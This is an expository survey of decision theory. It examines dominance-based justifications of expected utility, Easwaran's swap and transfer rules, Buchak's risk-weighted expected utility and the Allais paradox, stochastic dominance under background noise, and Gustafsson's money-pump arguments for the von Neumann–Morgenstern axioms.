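The proof is correct, but it relies on excluding mixed strategies. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1,000. If the player chooses at random among the first 2,000 numbers, she loses with a probability of at most 1/2,000 in each state. Her average payoff in every state is then at least 0.9995 − 0.5 = 0.4995, which is better than passing. For any other finite utilities, a long enough list of numbers has the same effect. So passing is dominated if the player may randomise and values the result by its average. The counterexample refutes the conjecture as stated, where dominance compares outcomes without averaging, and confirms how much Wald's theorem depends on mixed strategies.

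One reader of the post objected that the conjecture relies too heavily on dominance, because a player who refuses every bet she could lose, however good the odds, seems to be making a mistake even if her strategy is undominated. The post's author replied that the theorem was supposed to prove, among other things, that odds exist. The author is right that a foundational argument can't assume what it is meant to prove. Another reader predicted that undominated strategies would come closer to maximising expected utility as games became more complex. The author doubted this, and said that even if true it would be much weaker than the usual claims.

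The post also discusses restricted versions of the conjecture. For games with a single turn, it describes the result as an application of Wald's theorem, but says this case is too narrow to support the general claim. The counterexample still applies if every play of the game ends but there is no limit on how long it can take. The author did not know whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

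The number of turns is probably the wrong thing to restrict. The counterexample is a single choice, between passing and naming a number, spread over many turns, and it works because there are infinitely many numbers. If a game has a maximum length and finitely many states, observations and actions, it has finitely many strategies, and each can be treated as one option. Wald's theorem then applies directly, provided the outcomes have utilities and the player values mixtures by their average utility. Without complete preferences, the result can fail even in a finite game, as Alice's choice between A, B and C shows with one turn and two states.

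## Adding indifference to dominance: from sure improvements to expected utility

Wald's theorem assumes that an agent values a coin toss by the average of its results. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran tries to justify this assumption, again starting from dominance. He assumes that the agent already has probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes, and asks why she should use them to rank options by expected utility. The probabilities could come from the accuracy arguments, which don't depend on how she chooses among gambles.

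In papers from 2002 and 2004, Martin Peterson had also argued directly from probabilities and utilities, but he aimed only to identify the best available option. Easwaran wants to rank the other options too, partly because some irrational choices are worse than others.

### How indifference extends dominance

Easwaran begins with strict dominance and adds rules that require the agent to be indifferent between certain options. If she must prefer A to B, and must be indifferent between B and C, she must also prefer A to C. So each indifference rule adds to the preferences she must have, even though only dominance requires a preference by itself.

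A badly chosen indifference rule could contradict dominance. Easwaran calls a rule compatible with a set of required preferences if it never makes two options equivalent when the agent must prefer one to the other. The rules must be compatible when used together, because a chain of equivalences that uses two rules can link an option to one that dominates it, even if neither rule could do so alone. If the rules are jointly compatible, a later rule can add preferences but can't reverse earlier ones, so someone who rejects the last rule can still keep the earlier rules and the preferences they produce.

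The method assumes that preference should carry over from an option to its equivalents. It also uses intermediate options that nobody has offered the agent. Easwaran answers that the rules govern the preferences she ought to have if she considered those options, so she needn't be able to choose them or even think of them.

### Swapping outcomes

Under the first rule, swapping outcomes between equally probable states makes no difference. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcomes of two options, (10,0) and (1,11), where the first number is the utility on heads and the second the utility on tails. Neither option dominates the other. But by the first rule, the agent is indifferent between (10,0) and (0,10), and (1,11) is better than (0,10) in both states. The agent must therefore prefer (1,11) to (10,0).

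When there are finitely many equally probable states, we can rearrange each option's outcomes from worst to best. One option stochastically dominates another exactly when its rearranged list is at least as good at every place and better at some place. For example, (4,1,7) becomes (1,4,7) and (6,3,0) becomes (0,3,6), so the first stochastically dominates the second. If one list is better at every place, strict dominance and the swap rule together require preferring that option. If the lists tie at some places, the argument needs weak dominance, which is compatible with the swap rule when there are finitely many states and all have positive probability.

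The rule needs enough equally probable states to swap. If three states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, no rearrangement swaps the first with the other two. Easwaran assumes a richer set of states, such as the possible results of an endless series of coin tosses, in which sets with the same probability can always be swapped. He then derives stochastic dominance for options in which every possible outcome has positive probability, and conjectures that the result holds for other options.

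Compatibility is easy to prove for finitely many states with ranked outcomes. If A is better than B in every state, A's best outcome is better than B's best outcome. Swaps leave the list of outcomes unchanged, so they cannot turn B into A.

Weak dominance can conflict with the swap rule when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a spinner can stop at any point on a circle. One option pays n at the point n radians counterclockwise from a mark, for every integer n, and 0 everywhere else. If we turn this pattern of payoffs one radian clockwise, the payoff rises by 1 at each of those points and stays the same elsewhere. The new option weakly dominates the old one, but the swap rule makes them equivalent because turning the circle preserves every probability. Easwaran would give up weak dominance here and keep the swap rule. That seems right, since the two options differ only on a set of points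 with probability 0.

Strict dominance can also conflict with the swap rule if probabilities are only finitely additive. Suppose there is a state for every integer, and the agent treats them all alike in assigning probabilities. Shifting every payoff by one state can turn an option that pays n in state n into one that pays n + 1. The swap rule requires the agent to be indifferent between the two options, even though the second is better in every state. Easwaran proves that this conflict can't arise if outcomes have numerical utilities and the addition rule for probabilities also covers infinite series of exclusive propositions.

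The swap rule also depends on judging that two states are equally probable. Easwaran considers an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If the agent treats the colours as interchangeable, she must prefer a $2 prize on white to a $1 prize on black. If she doesn't treat them as interchangeable, the rule doesn't apply to bets on different colours. She might want to prefer a $2 prize on either colour to a $1 prize on the other without being indifferent between the two $1 prizes. Easwaran concedes that his method can't produce these preferences, because they go beyond dominance without any new indifference to support them.

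### Moving utility between states

Swaps and dominance still don't settle whether to prefer (3,0) on a fair coin or a sure 1. The second rule, which concerns transfers of utility, settles this. Suppose option A is better than option B by d in every state in one set, worse by d in every state in another, equally probable set, and equally good in all other states. The agent must then be indifferent between A and B. She must also be indifferent between any two options connected by a chain of such transfers.

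Moving 4.5 units from tails to heads turns (1,10) into (5.5,5.5). This strictly dominates (5,5), so the agent must prefer (1,10) to (5,5).

The traveller example from the first section shows how the rule works when the states aren't equally probable. Suppose the probability of heavy traffic is 0.6. We can divide heavy traffic into six equally probable states and light traffic into four, for instance by adding the result of a spinner to the description of each state. Taking the bus is worth −2 in six of the ten states and 1 in the other four. If she gives up 1.8 in each of the four and gains 1.2 in each of the six, she moves 7.2 units and ends up with −0.8 in every state. That is better than the −1 she gets by walking, so she must prefer the bus.

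Easwaran proves the general result for options whose utilities have an upper and a lower bound. Suppose A has a higher expected utility than B. We can find an option A′ that is slightly worse than A in every state, and an option B′ that is slightly better than B in every state, such that both have finitely many outcomes with rational utilities and probabilities, and the expected utility of A′ is still higher. Transfers turn each of these into a constant option worth its own expected utility in every state. This gives the chain

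A ≻ A′ ~ EU(A′) ≻ EU(B′) ~ B′ ≻ B,

in which every preference comes from strict dominance and every indifference from transfers. The proof also assumes that we can always divide a set of states with positive probability into less probable parts.

The transfer rule is compatible with strict dominance because a transfer takes away as much probability-weighted utility as it adds, which leaves expected utility unchanged. An option that strictly dominates another has more utility in every state, and so has higher expected utility. No chain of transfers can therefore lead from the dominated option to the dominating one. This argument isn't circular, because it uses expected utility only to check that the rules don't contradict each other.

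Weak dominance again fails with infinitely many states. Suppose an infinitely thin dart lands somewhere on a line, and the agent starts with 0 at every point. We add 1 on the left half, including the midpoint, and subtract 1 on the rest. Then we add 1 on the right half, also including the midpoint, and subtract 1 on the rest. The result is 2 at the midpoint and 0 everywhere else, which weakly dominates what she started with.

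The construction is convincing only if differences in utility are meaningful before the agent has any preferences among gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure utilities with lotteries, and on their scale, (1,10) is equivalent to (5.5,5.5) by definition. If Easwaran used that scale, he would be assuming what he wants to prove. He therefore takes differences in value as given, and leaves open what in the agent's psychology determines them. Easwaran also says his theory needs assumptions about as strong as the classical ones. Its advantage is that it introduces them one at a time, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

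### Infinite and undefined expectations

The rules also rank some options that expected utility can't compare. The St. Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ units if a coin first lands heads on toss n, so its expected utility is infinite. By the swap rule, it is equivalent to the same game played for tails. A version that pays 2ⁿ + 1 is better than either, although its expected utility is also infinite. The St. Petersburg game is also worth less than the same game with a side bet on a separate coin that pays 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The transfer rule lets us move 1.5 units from heads to tails, so the side bet pays 1.5 or 0.5 and adds something in every state.

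Easwaran's rules leave other comparisons open. In the Pasadena game of Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, gains and losses both grow without limit in a way that leaves the expectation undefined. The rules can't rank this game against any sure amount. They also don't rank options whose outcomes the agent can't compare, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood. Easwaran doesn't know whether further rules will settle such cases or whether the options are truly incomparable.

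### Risk-weighted expected utility

Most of the disagreement is about the transfer rule. It allows a gain of one unit in a state where the agent is doing well to make up for a loss of one unit in an equally probable state where she is doing badly. Everyone can agree that this is wrong for money, because $1,000 usually matters more to someone who is poor, but utilities already take that into account. Lara Buchak argues that an agent may still care how utility is spread across the states and may reasonably give more weight to the worse ones.

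In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Buchak sets out a rule that allows for this. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The option is sure to give at least u(x₁). It has some probability of improving on this by u(x₂) − u(x₁), a smaller probability of a further improvement, and so on. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting it. Buchak multiplies it by a function r of that probability:

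REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(at least xₙ)) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that the agent may not get count for less than their probability. The value of (1,10) on a fair coin is then

1 + (1/2)² × (10 − 1) = 3.25,

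so she prefers (5,5), which is worth 5.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up with a 0.2 probability of utility 1, 0.5 of utility 4, 0.29 of utility 6 and 0.01 of utility 7.

| Risk function | Start-up | Stable job |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 4.01 | 4 |
| r(p) = p² (avoids risk) | 3.10 | 4 |
| r(p) = √p (seeks risk) | 4.88 | 4 |

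None of these agents violates stochastic dominance. When r is strictly increasing, an option that stochastically dominates another gets at least as much weight at every level of utility and more at some. These agents also accept the swap rule, because the formula depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which states produce them.

The agent rejects the transfer rule but could adopt another. With r(p) = p² and a fair coin, utility has a weight of 3/4 in the worse state and 1/4 in the better state. She is therefore indifferent about giving up three units in the better state for one in the worse, provided the better state doesn't become the worse one. This makes (1,10) equivalent to (2,7), then to (3,4), and finally to (3.25,3.25), which (5,5) strictly dominates. Dominance combined with this rate of exchange therefore requires her to prefer (5,5) to (1,10), while Easwaran's rate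 leads to the opposite preference. Dominance alone gives no reason to choose one rate over the other.

Easwaran expects that a modified transfer rule could generate Buchak's theory in this way. Buchak proves a representation theorem from weaker axioms than the classical ones. One of these axioms restricts comparisons of trade-offs to options that rank the states in the same order from worst to best.

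Stochastic dominance permits even more extreme caution. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) considers functions that give the worst outcome infinite weight. An agent with such a function prefers (5,5) to (4.99, 1,000,000), and compares the other outcomes only when the worst ones are equal. But the familiar rule of looking only at the worst case violates stochastic dominance, because it makes (1,10) and (1,5) equally good.

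Considering several choices together gives some support to the one-for-one rate. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² must choose between (1,10) and (5,5), and also between (10,1) and (5,5), with the same coin toss deciding both. If she evaluates the choices separately, she takes (5,5) each time and gets (10,10), although the two gambles together would have given her (11,11). As with the cautious agent in the previous section, this counts against her only if she must evaluate each choice separately rather than apply her formula to the total. The next section discusses other critics, who use sequences of choices.

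### The Allais choices

Buchak's main evidence comes from Allais's cases. In the usual version, a lottery has 100 tickets:

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| L3 | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Ahmed reports in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. They like the certainty of L1. With either L3 or L4 they will probably win nothing, so they accept L4's slightly lower chance of a much larger prize.

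No utilities fit both preferences. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers L1 to L2 must have

0.11 · u($1 million) > 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u(nothing),

and anyone who prefers L4 to L3 must have the opposite. The 89 tickets in the first column drop out of both comparisons because they pay the same within each pair. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. The usual choices therefore violate the independence axiom, which makes shared components irrelevant.

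Risk-weighted expected utility does fit them. Here are the values if the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

| | Expected utility | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the same function gives the usual choices whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million.

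The single ticket in the last column explains the difference. Choosing L2 over L1 turns it from a winning ticket into the only losing one, so the loss falls at the bottom of the ranking and has a weight of r(1) − r(0.99) = 0.0199. Choosing L4 over L3 adds it to 89 tickets that already lose, and the loss has a weight of only r(0.11) − r(0.10) = 0.0021. The gain on the ten tickets has a weight of 0.01 in both choices. According to the transfer rule, the loss should also count equally in both.

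*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes three responses. We can give up expected utility, call the usual choices irrational, or describe the outcomes more finely. On the third response, getting nothing with L2 is worse than getting nothing with L4, because by choosing L2 the agent passed up a sure million and will regret it. Giving the two outcomes different utilities then makes her choices consistent with expected utility. This is reasonable if she would feel the regret. But if we may add to the description whatever makes her choices fit, expected utility no longer rules anything out. Buchak rejects the third response and defends the first.

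Ahmed notes that a mismatch between Savage's theory and people's actual choices may be irrelevant to what they ought to do. The better evidence is that people have an intelligible reason for these choices, and many stick to it after they understand the conflict with expected utility. This supports Buchak's claim that the transfer rule is a substantive view about risk and doesn't follow from wanting better outcomes.

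### Background risk in place of the transfer rule

Stochastic dominance may be enough by itself once we account for the agent's other uncertainties. A person offered a bet also faces risks to her job, her health and the value of her house. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if X and Y are gambles with finite expected values and X has the higher one, there is a random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. The converse also holds, so no such noise can make the gamble with the lower expected value dominate the other. If a finite list of gambles all have different expected values and thin enough tails, adding a single Z to each can make stochastic dominance rank the whole list by expected value.

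To see why, let F_X(t) be the probability that X is at most t, and let f be the density of Z. The two equations behind the proof are

E(X) − E(Y) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] dt

and

F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] · f(s − t) dt.

The left side of the second equation must be at least 0 for every s. The noise gives each difference between the gambles a weight of f(s − t). If f is almost flat over the range where the gambles differ, the weights are almost equal, and the second integral has the same sign as the first. It is hard to find noise for which this works at every s, including far out in the tails.

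Consider the choice between (1,10) and (5,5) when Z has the density e^(−|z|/30)/60, which falls off exponentially on both sides of 0 and has a standard deviation of about 42. The gamble would fail to dominate the sure 5 if it were more likely to end in a very bad total. The probability of ending below a given low total is proportional to e^(−5/30) ≈ 0.846 for the sure 5 and to the average of e^(−1/30) and e^(−10/30), about 0.842, for the gamble, so the gamble is slightly less likely to end below any such total. The same is true at every other level, so with this noise (1,10) stochastically dominates (5,5).

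A normal distribution can't do this, however large its variance. Its tails fall off at a faster rate further out, so a gamble that might yield 1 is far more likely than a sure 5 to produce a low enough total. With exponential tails, the ratio between these probabilities stays the same however low the total.

In general, the noise must be independent of the gambles. It must also have no upper or lower limit, and tails at least roughly as thick as exponential ones, unless the gambles have special features that make this unnecessary. Most of the noise can still be normally distributed. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise that is about 99% normal, has a standard deviation of $3,525, and makes accepting the bet stochastically dominate refusing it. For a bet that wins $100 or loses $50, they need a standard deviation of $4,551. They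 regard these amounts as plausible for people who might lose their job or whose house might change in value.

This creates a difficulty for Buchak's defence of the Allais choices. With the utilities above, L2 has a higher expected utility than L1, and L4 than L3, so some independent noise makes L2 stochastically dominate L1 and L4 stochastically dominate L3. An agent who faces this noise and applies Buchak's formula to her total prospects will choose L2 and L4, and so no longer has the usual Allais preferences. If she leaves the noise out of her calculation and chooses L1, she ends up with stochastically dominated prospects, like the participants in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments who evaluated their two decisions separately. Buchak defends her treatment of the Allais choices against Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). On the difficulty raised here,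 she can fairly say that nobody has shown that real people face noise of the right size and shape when millions of dollars are at stake.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, builds a decision theory on results of this kind, which he found independently. He proposes that one option is rationally better than another only if the first stochastically dominates the second. Someone who cares about how much value there is in the universe is extremely uncertain about the total, whatever she does. With enough of this uncertainty, many options with higher expected value become stochastically dominant, so she must choose them even if we don't assume the transfer rule.

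Tarsney's theory is deliberately weaker than expected utility when a tiny probability of an enormous gain is at stake. Suppose an agent can have one unit for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of two million units. The gamble has twice the expected value, but exponential noise makes it stochastically dominant only if the 30 in the density above is raised to at least 1.25 million. If the agent has less background uncertainty than that, the theory allows her to take the sure unit.

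Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither stochastically dominates the other, and prefers to keep stochastic dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Without background uncertainty, Tarsney's theory does allow an agent to refuse (1,10) in favor of a sure 2. Someone who thinks this refusal is irrational in itself can accept the theory's verdict under background uncertainty, but not its reason for that verdict.

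The argument also requires the value of an option to add to the value of everything else. This is natural for someone counting lives saved across the whole world, but less natural for someone choosing between careers, because the value of a risky job may depend on her health or savings, and then the noise isn't independent of the choice. A related theorem by Pomatto and colleagues also relies heavily on additivity. It concerns rules that assign each gamble a sure amount, never rank a stochastically dominated gamble higher, and value two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. If such a rule also values a sure 1 at 1, it must be the expected value. Buchak's formula violates the condition about sums. With r(p) = p², it values one coin toss for 1 or 10 at 3.25, but two independent tosses together at 7.625, which is more than twice as much.

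## Arguments from sequences of trades: transitivity, independence and continuity

Easwaran and Buchak both start with an agent who has probabilities and utilities, and disagree about how she should combine them. Money pump arguments start with only her preferences among lotteries. For each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes trades that an agent who violates the axiom would accept to her disadvantage. For three of the axioms, she pays for something she could have kept for free.

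### The standard pump and foresight

Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

A trader can lead her in a circle, like the diner in the pizza example, with the payment last. She swaps A for C and then C for B, after which the trader offers her A back for one cent. Let A− be cup A with one cent less in her pocket. If she prefers A− to B, she accepts and ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

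The pump needs that last preference. If she prefers A to B but would not pay anything to get A instead, the trader gets nothing. Gustafsson therefore assumes that she would make some small payment to satisfy any strict preference. Formally, if X ≻ Y, there is a slightly worse version of X, written X−, such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y. The payment can be in anything she cares about. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of the book, takes the assumption to be that any valued state can get better or worse by an arbitrary amount. That overstates the assumption, since one sufficiently small loss is enough. Someone who cares only about whole cents is a harder case, because no payment would leave her with an amount she values between $1.01 and $1.00. Gustafsson suggests that she pay by accepting a small chance of losing a cent. The trader then profits only with some probability but still risks nothing.

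A more serious flaw in the standard pump is that an agent who knows what offers are coming can avoid the loss. She has to know the whole sequence in advance for the loss to show irrationality, since losing to a trader who knows more than you do isn't irrational. But then she can use backward induction, predicting her last choice first and working back to the present. At the third offer she would take A− over B. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, and refusing it leaves her with C, which she prefers. So she would refuse the second offer, which makes the first a choice between C and A. She takes C, stops trading, and pays nothing.

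### A pump that works against foresight

Wlodek Rabinowicz avoided this problem in 2000. In his version, the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, making at most three offers in total, and backward induction then leads her to A−. But this reasoning relies on predictions about what she would do after an irrational choice, and someone who has just acted irrationally has little reason to trust that she will be rational from then on.

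Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by asking for the payment first. The agent again starts with A:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a cent, and the trader leaves | A− | She gets offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | She gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A |

At the third offer she would take C. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between A− and B, and she pays the cent and takes A−. If she had refused all three offers, she would have been left with A.

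Backward induction recommends only choices that end the trading here, so the argument needs to assume only that she stays rational, and expects to, as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. She would then take C there, which makes it irrational to refuse B at the second offer and contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. Refusing B would then have to be irrational, so she would accept it. But then it was irrational to refuse A− at the first offer, which is again a contradiction. So the only rational choice is to pay for A− at the first offer.

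The same method works for longer cycles, with one more offer for each extra option. If adding the same small sum to every option never changes her preferences, the trader can also add more rounds before these and take over $1,000,000 from her.

Arif Ahmed proposed a defence called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, whenever she can, any step that could lead, through permissible choices, to something she would not have picked from the full list of plans. She would not pick A− from a list that includes A, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still applies to her, and he also builds a pump in which self-regulation does not help. In this pump, she holds a gamble that gives her each cup with probability 1/3. The trader will leave if she pays him one cent. If she refuses, he waits for the result and then offers her, for two cents, the cup she prefers to the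 one she has won.

| | Wins A | Wins B | Wins C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | A | B | C |
| Pay one cent at the start | A, less 1 cent | B, less 1 cent | C, less 1 cent |
| Refuse, then swap | C, less 2 cents | A, less 2 cents | B, less 2 cents |

If the sums are small enough, she would swap whichever cup she won. Paying at the start gives her the same chances of the same cups for a cent less, so she pays. Self-regulation doesn't forbid this, because she would pick neither of the two results open to her if she could choose from the full list.

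### What the argument assumes

Beyond backward induction and the small payment, Gustafsson relies on four premises.

The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept by refusing every offer. This applies dominance to plans, but in a restricted form. He doesn't condemn every dominated plan, because endless sequences of offers would then make ordinary preferences irrational. Suppose a trader gives an agent a dollar each time she says yes, but takes it all back and a dollar more if she never stops. Every plan is then dominated, because stopping one offer later always gains her another dollar, and never stopping loses her one. She can still avoid exploitation by stopping at some point.

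Another premise is that if certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation. This is dominance read as a claim about dispositions. Gustafsson defends it on the grounds that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which traders she happens to meet.

He also assumes that the sequence of offers is possible, and he relies on separability, the assumption that only what the agent can still reach should affect a choice. Separability is the assumption at issue in Elga's two bets.

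Several writers object that the plan of refusing everything isn't available at the first offer, because the agent can't make her later self carry it out. Gustafsson accepts that paying is then the rational choice, given her preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because their circular structure makes the better plan unavailable. Johanna Thoma argues that this criticism mixes two standards. An agent using backward induction judges each choice by the prospects still open, whereas the result counts as a loss only relative to the prospects open at the start. Gustafsson answers that the two standards never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, so a conflict is evidence of irrationality. That answer is persuasive only to someone who already accepts both standards, since an agent who accepts just one has no conflict to resolve.

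### Transitivity

Preferences can violate transitivity without containing a cycle of strict preference. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. The pump above doesn't work on her because it requires a strict cycle.

Gustafsson first assumes completeness, which he defends with a separate pump that the next section discusses. He then uses small payments to break the ties. Suppose she would pay two cents to have three lumps rather than one. She can't taste the difference between two lumps for a cent and three for two cents, so she prefers the cheaper cup. For the same reason, she prefers one lump for free to two for a cent. Her preferences now form a strict cycle:

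one lump free ≻ two lumps for 1 cent ≻ three lumps for 2 cents ≻ one lump free.

The extra premise is that if she is indifferent between two options and one is made slightly worse, she then prefers the other. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity. Some people would also reject it, because they might have no preference between free trips to Austin and Boston and still have none if the Boston trip cost a dollar. He replies that the pump against incomplete preferences also works against such people, so this part of the case for transitivity depends heavily on that pump.

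His other argument replaces the cups with gambles on a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Second gamble | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Third gamble | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The first gamble is better than the second if the die lands on 1 or 2, and equally good otherwise, so it dominates the second. In the same way, the second dominates the third and the third dominates the first. An agent who obeys dominance therefore has a strict cycle of preferences among the gambles, which the trader can exploit. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, calls an earlier version of this argument the most interesting attempt to go beyond cycles. The argument requires the agent to have preferences about the gambles as well as the cups, and the trader to be able to supply the gambles.

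When the prizes are cups of coffee, the argument for transitivity uses only statewise dominance. But the later argument for independence also requires transitivity for lotteries. When the prizes are lotteries, comparing them in each column requires a stronger principle, which is very close to independence.

Weaker premises are enough to argue that strict preference alone is transitive. The remaining case is A ≻ B ≻ C with A ~ C. Gustafsson's sequence offers an agent A−, then B, then a slightly improved C, and finally a choice between C and A. Since she might end up with plain C at the last step, she would take the improved C before it. She would therefore take B one step earlier, and so she accepts A− at the start. This version still requires completeness, and it doesn't cover the person who cares only about taste.

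### Independence

Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the larger prize. This violates independence, because the second choice is between a 2/3 chance of getting the coin toss and a 2/3 chance of getting the sure $1 million, with nothing otherwise.

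Gustafsson's tree for such preferences starts with a ticket whose holder rolls a die. She gets nothing if she rolls a 5 or 6, and tosses a coin for $3 million if she rolls 1 to 4. Before the roll, the trader offers to leave if she pays him $1. If she refuses and rolls 1 to 4, he will offer her a sure $1 million in place of the coin toss.

| | 5 or 6 | 1 to 4, heads | 1 to 4, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
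| Refuse both offers | 0 | $3,000,000 | 0 |
| Pay $1 at the start | −$1 | $2,999,999 | −$1 |
| Refuse, then swap | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

She knows that after a good roll she would take the sure million, so refusing to pay gives her a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million, even after paying a dollar for it, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have been a dollar better off in every state.

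This argument doesn't need completeness or transitivity, but its conclusion is weaker than the axiom. If A is the better option, B is the worse one and C is what each is mixed with, the argument rules out only a reversal, where A ≻ B but pB + (1−p)C ≻ pA + (1−p)C. Someone could still prefer A to B and be indifferent between the mixtures. To rule that out, Gustafsson introduces A−, which is slightly worse than A but still better than B. By stochastic dominance, the mixture with A is better than the one with A−. Since she is indifferent between the mixtures with A and B, transitivity implies that she prefers the mixture with B to the one with A−. But she prefers A− to B, so this is the reversal already ruled out. Completeness excludes the remaining possibility, that she neither prefers one of the original mixtures nor is indifferent between them.

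Another of his trees, adapted from Howard Raiffa, is aimed at the best-known counterexamples to independence. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known chances. Suppose such a person holds a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is red or yellow, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. A trader offers to leave if she pays him $1. If she refuses, he tosses the coin and then offers to replace her ticket, for $2, with a bet on "black or yellow" after heads or on red after tails. Suppose her preferences are strong enough for her to accept either swap.

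| | Red, heads | Red, tails | Black, heads | Black, tails | Yellow, heads | Yellow, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Pay $1 at the start | 99 | −1 | −1 | 99 | 99 | −1 |
| Refuse, then swap | −2 | 98 | 98 | −2 | 98 | −2 |

Whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other, so the unknown proportion makes no difference. Paying at the start gives her the same even chance as swapping later, at half the cost, so she pays. But she would have been a dollar better off in every state if she had refused both offers. A tree of the same shape gives an argument against the usual Allais choices. The comparison between paying and swapping combines dominance with a rearrangement of equally probable states. Buchak's risk-weighted agents accept both principles, so they can't avoid the argument by rejecting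 that step.

### Why the sure-thing principle says more than dominance

According to Savage's sure-thing principle, you should now prefer one option to another if you would prefer it on learning that an event has occurred and would like it at least as much on learning that the event hasn't occurred. Gustafsson uses a version for any number of events. The principle sounds like dominance, but it differs from statewise dominance because what an option yields in an event may itself be a lottery.

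The ticket holder's two unpaid plans show the difference. If we combine the two columns for a roll of 1 to 4, the table becomes:

| | 5 or 6 | 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, then swap | 0 | a sure $1 million |
| Refuse both offers | 0 | a coin toss for $3 million |

The plans are equally good in the first column, and she prefers the sure million in the second, so the sure-thing principle requires her to prefer swapping. But neither plan dominates the other in the full table, because refusing both offers does better when the coin lands heads and swapping does better when it lands tails. The sure-thing principle compares options one part at a time, so it needs separability, meaning that her ranking within one part of a lottery must not depend on the other part. Demski's argument about coin tosses needed the same assumption.

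She rejects this because a coin toss that might leave her with nothing bothers her much more when she could otherwise be sure of a prize than when she already has a good chance of getting nothing. Gustafsson acknowledges that using the sure-thing principle to establish transitivity may seem to partly assume independence, and that the argument from small payments is better in this respect.

His tree for independence makes the same assumption about time. It assumes that after a good roll, the agent chooses as if the roll had never happened, still preferring a sure million as she did when she considered it alone. If she may still take into account the risk she has just taken, she need not swap, and then she has no reason to pay the dollar.

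### Continuity

Continuity, in the form Gustafsson uses, requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. His example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death to get the second bar.

By the premise about small payments, she prefers getting two bars and paying some small amount to getting one bar. She also prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. So if she holds a gamble that gives her two bars with probability q and death otherwise, she will pay that same amount to have two bars for certain, however close q is to 1. In the opposite kind of violation, an agent prefers any chance of A, however small, to B. She will pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of A.

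Neither agent suffers a sure loss. In the state where the gamble would have killed her, the first agent gains a lot from her payment. Gustafsson therefore calls this only almost a money pump. The argument needs a further principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount when the chance of getting anything in return can be as small as you like. He thinks this principle is compelling, but perhaps less so than the ban on sure losses.

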